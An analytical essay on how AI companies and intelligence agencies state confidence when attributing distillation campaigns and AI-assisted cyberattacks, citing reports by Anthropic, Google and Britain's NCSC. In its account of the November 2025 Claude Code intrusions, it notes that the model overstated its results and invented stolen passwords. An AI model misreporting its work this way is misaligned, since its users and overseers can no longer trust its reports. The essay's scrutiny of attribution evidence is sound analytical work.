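Private companies have borrowed the intelligence agencies' vocabulary. Recorded Future, which sells threat reports, prints notes explaining that its likelihood terms follow ICD 203 and that its confidence levels follow the agencies' practice. Customers can therefore look up the probability range that "likely" refers to. The vocabulary is the easiest part of the directive to copy. It is harder to describe sources that clients want kept secret, or to set out alternatives when customers are buying answers.

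AI companies mostly take only the phrase "high confidence". Anthropic attributed each of the February 2026 campaigns with high confidence, on the basis of matching internet addresses, data attached to the requests and shared infrastructure. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That statement contains at least three judgments, and the evidence for them differs:

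- A particular company controlled the accounts. Addresses and infrastructure bear directly on this, although a shared proxy could mislead an investigator.
- The company wanted the answers for training. This depends on what the prompts asked for. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's included requests for "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", which few other customers would send in bulk.
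- All 16 million exchanges belonged to the campaigns. This depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked unremarkable alone, and any that Anthropic linked wrongly would inflate the total.

Anthropic could be right to have high confidence in the first and only moderate confidence in the third. According to The Slop, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Yet in September the agencies wrote the most about DeepSeek. On Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek's campaign was the least "industrial" of the three, though the company may have taken far more from other American providers.

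In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. It assessed with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Linking accounts to a government is harder than linking them to a company, because governments use contractors to hide their role and criminals sometimes imitate state groups. Several outside researchers complained that the report contained none of the technical details, such as addresses and file signatures, that would let other defenders look for the same group. Without those details, readers have to rely on the company's word for the attribution.

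An AI company gains attention, and perhaps political support, from a report that its product was powerful enough for a spy agency to use. But the report is also embarrassing for Anthropic, and it includes facts that make the product look less capable, such as Claude overstating its results and sometimes inventing stolen passwords. A company's admissions against its own interest are usually more credible than its boasts, so the account of what happened on Anthropic's own systems is fairly strong. The admissions add much less support to the claim about who was behind the activity.

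A company could make "high confidence" more meaningful with little extra work by stating separately how sure it is of the identity, purpose and size of a campaign, and by naming the explanation it found hardest to rule out. It could also give a rival lab the addresses and ask whether the same accounts appeared there. The agencies recommended this type of sharing for defence, but it would also improve attribution.

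### What attackers did and what they could do

Public assessments often mix events with capabilities. In its release on the September advisory, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, NSA first described what the companies had done. It then argued that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks, which "could be used" against the United States and its allies. Only the distillation is an event. The rest depends on at least three further judgments, for which NSA gave no probabilities: that distillation improved the models much, that the armed forces use those models, and that China would use the result in an attack.

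The House foreword has a similar jump. The chairmen wrote that Zhipu's model can build complete exploits and that anybody can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. These are claims about ability, which laboratories can test. The chairmen then described actual breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a model from a different company, DeepSeek. The breaches show that attackers use Chinese models, but not how much damage they could have done with an American one.

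Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It matched the accounts' behaviour to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and concluded that the ability to orchestrate an attack, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught. If skilled attackers hide better, the banned accounts will show less skill than attackers as a whole, and skill will seem to matter less than it does.

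Google came closest to addressing the working question in a report released on the same day as the advisory. According to CNN, Google's threat intelligence group wrote that hackers are "increasingly targeting AI assets", including proprietary models and source code. The group described assets "from model weights to cloud compute quotas" as high-value targets for espionage, extortion and theft of resources.

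In Google's statement, "targeting" can mean anything from scanning a server to copying a file, and it does not imply success. The list also combines very different crimes. Criminals who steal a customer's computing quota want to run their own programs at someone else's expense and may have no interest in weights. A rise in such thefts could account for much of an increase in attacks on "AI assets". An analyst estimating the chance of weight theft needs to know how many intruders reached systems that store a developer's weights. Without that figure, Google's statement is a reason to raise the expected number of attempts somewhat, but it provides very little evidence of how often they succeed.

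A British assessment shows how to write about capability without implying that something has already happened. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, assessed how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027, using the British yardstick's terms. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of hacking operations more effective. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, on the stated assumption that defences lagged or stayed the same. It judged advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027.

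Readers can dispute each of these judgments. A reader who expects defences to improve knows which one to discount, and the forecast about automation gives a date and a probability of about 25–35%. That forecast is hard to score, though, because "advanced" and "fully automated" need definitions. In the case Anthropic reported in November 2025, a model did most of the work and people made a few key decisions, which came close to meeting the forecast's criteria but did not clearly meet them.
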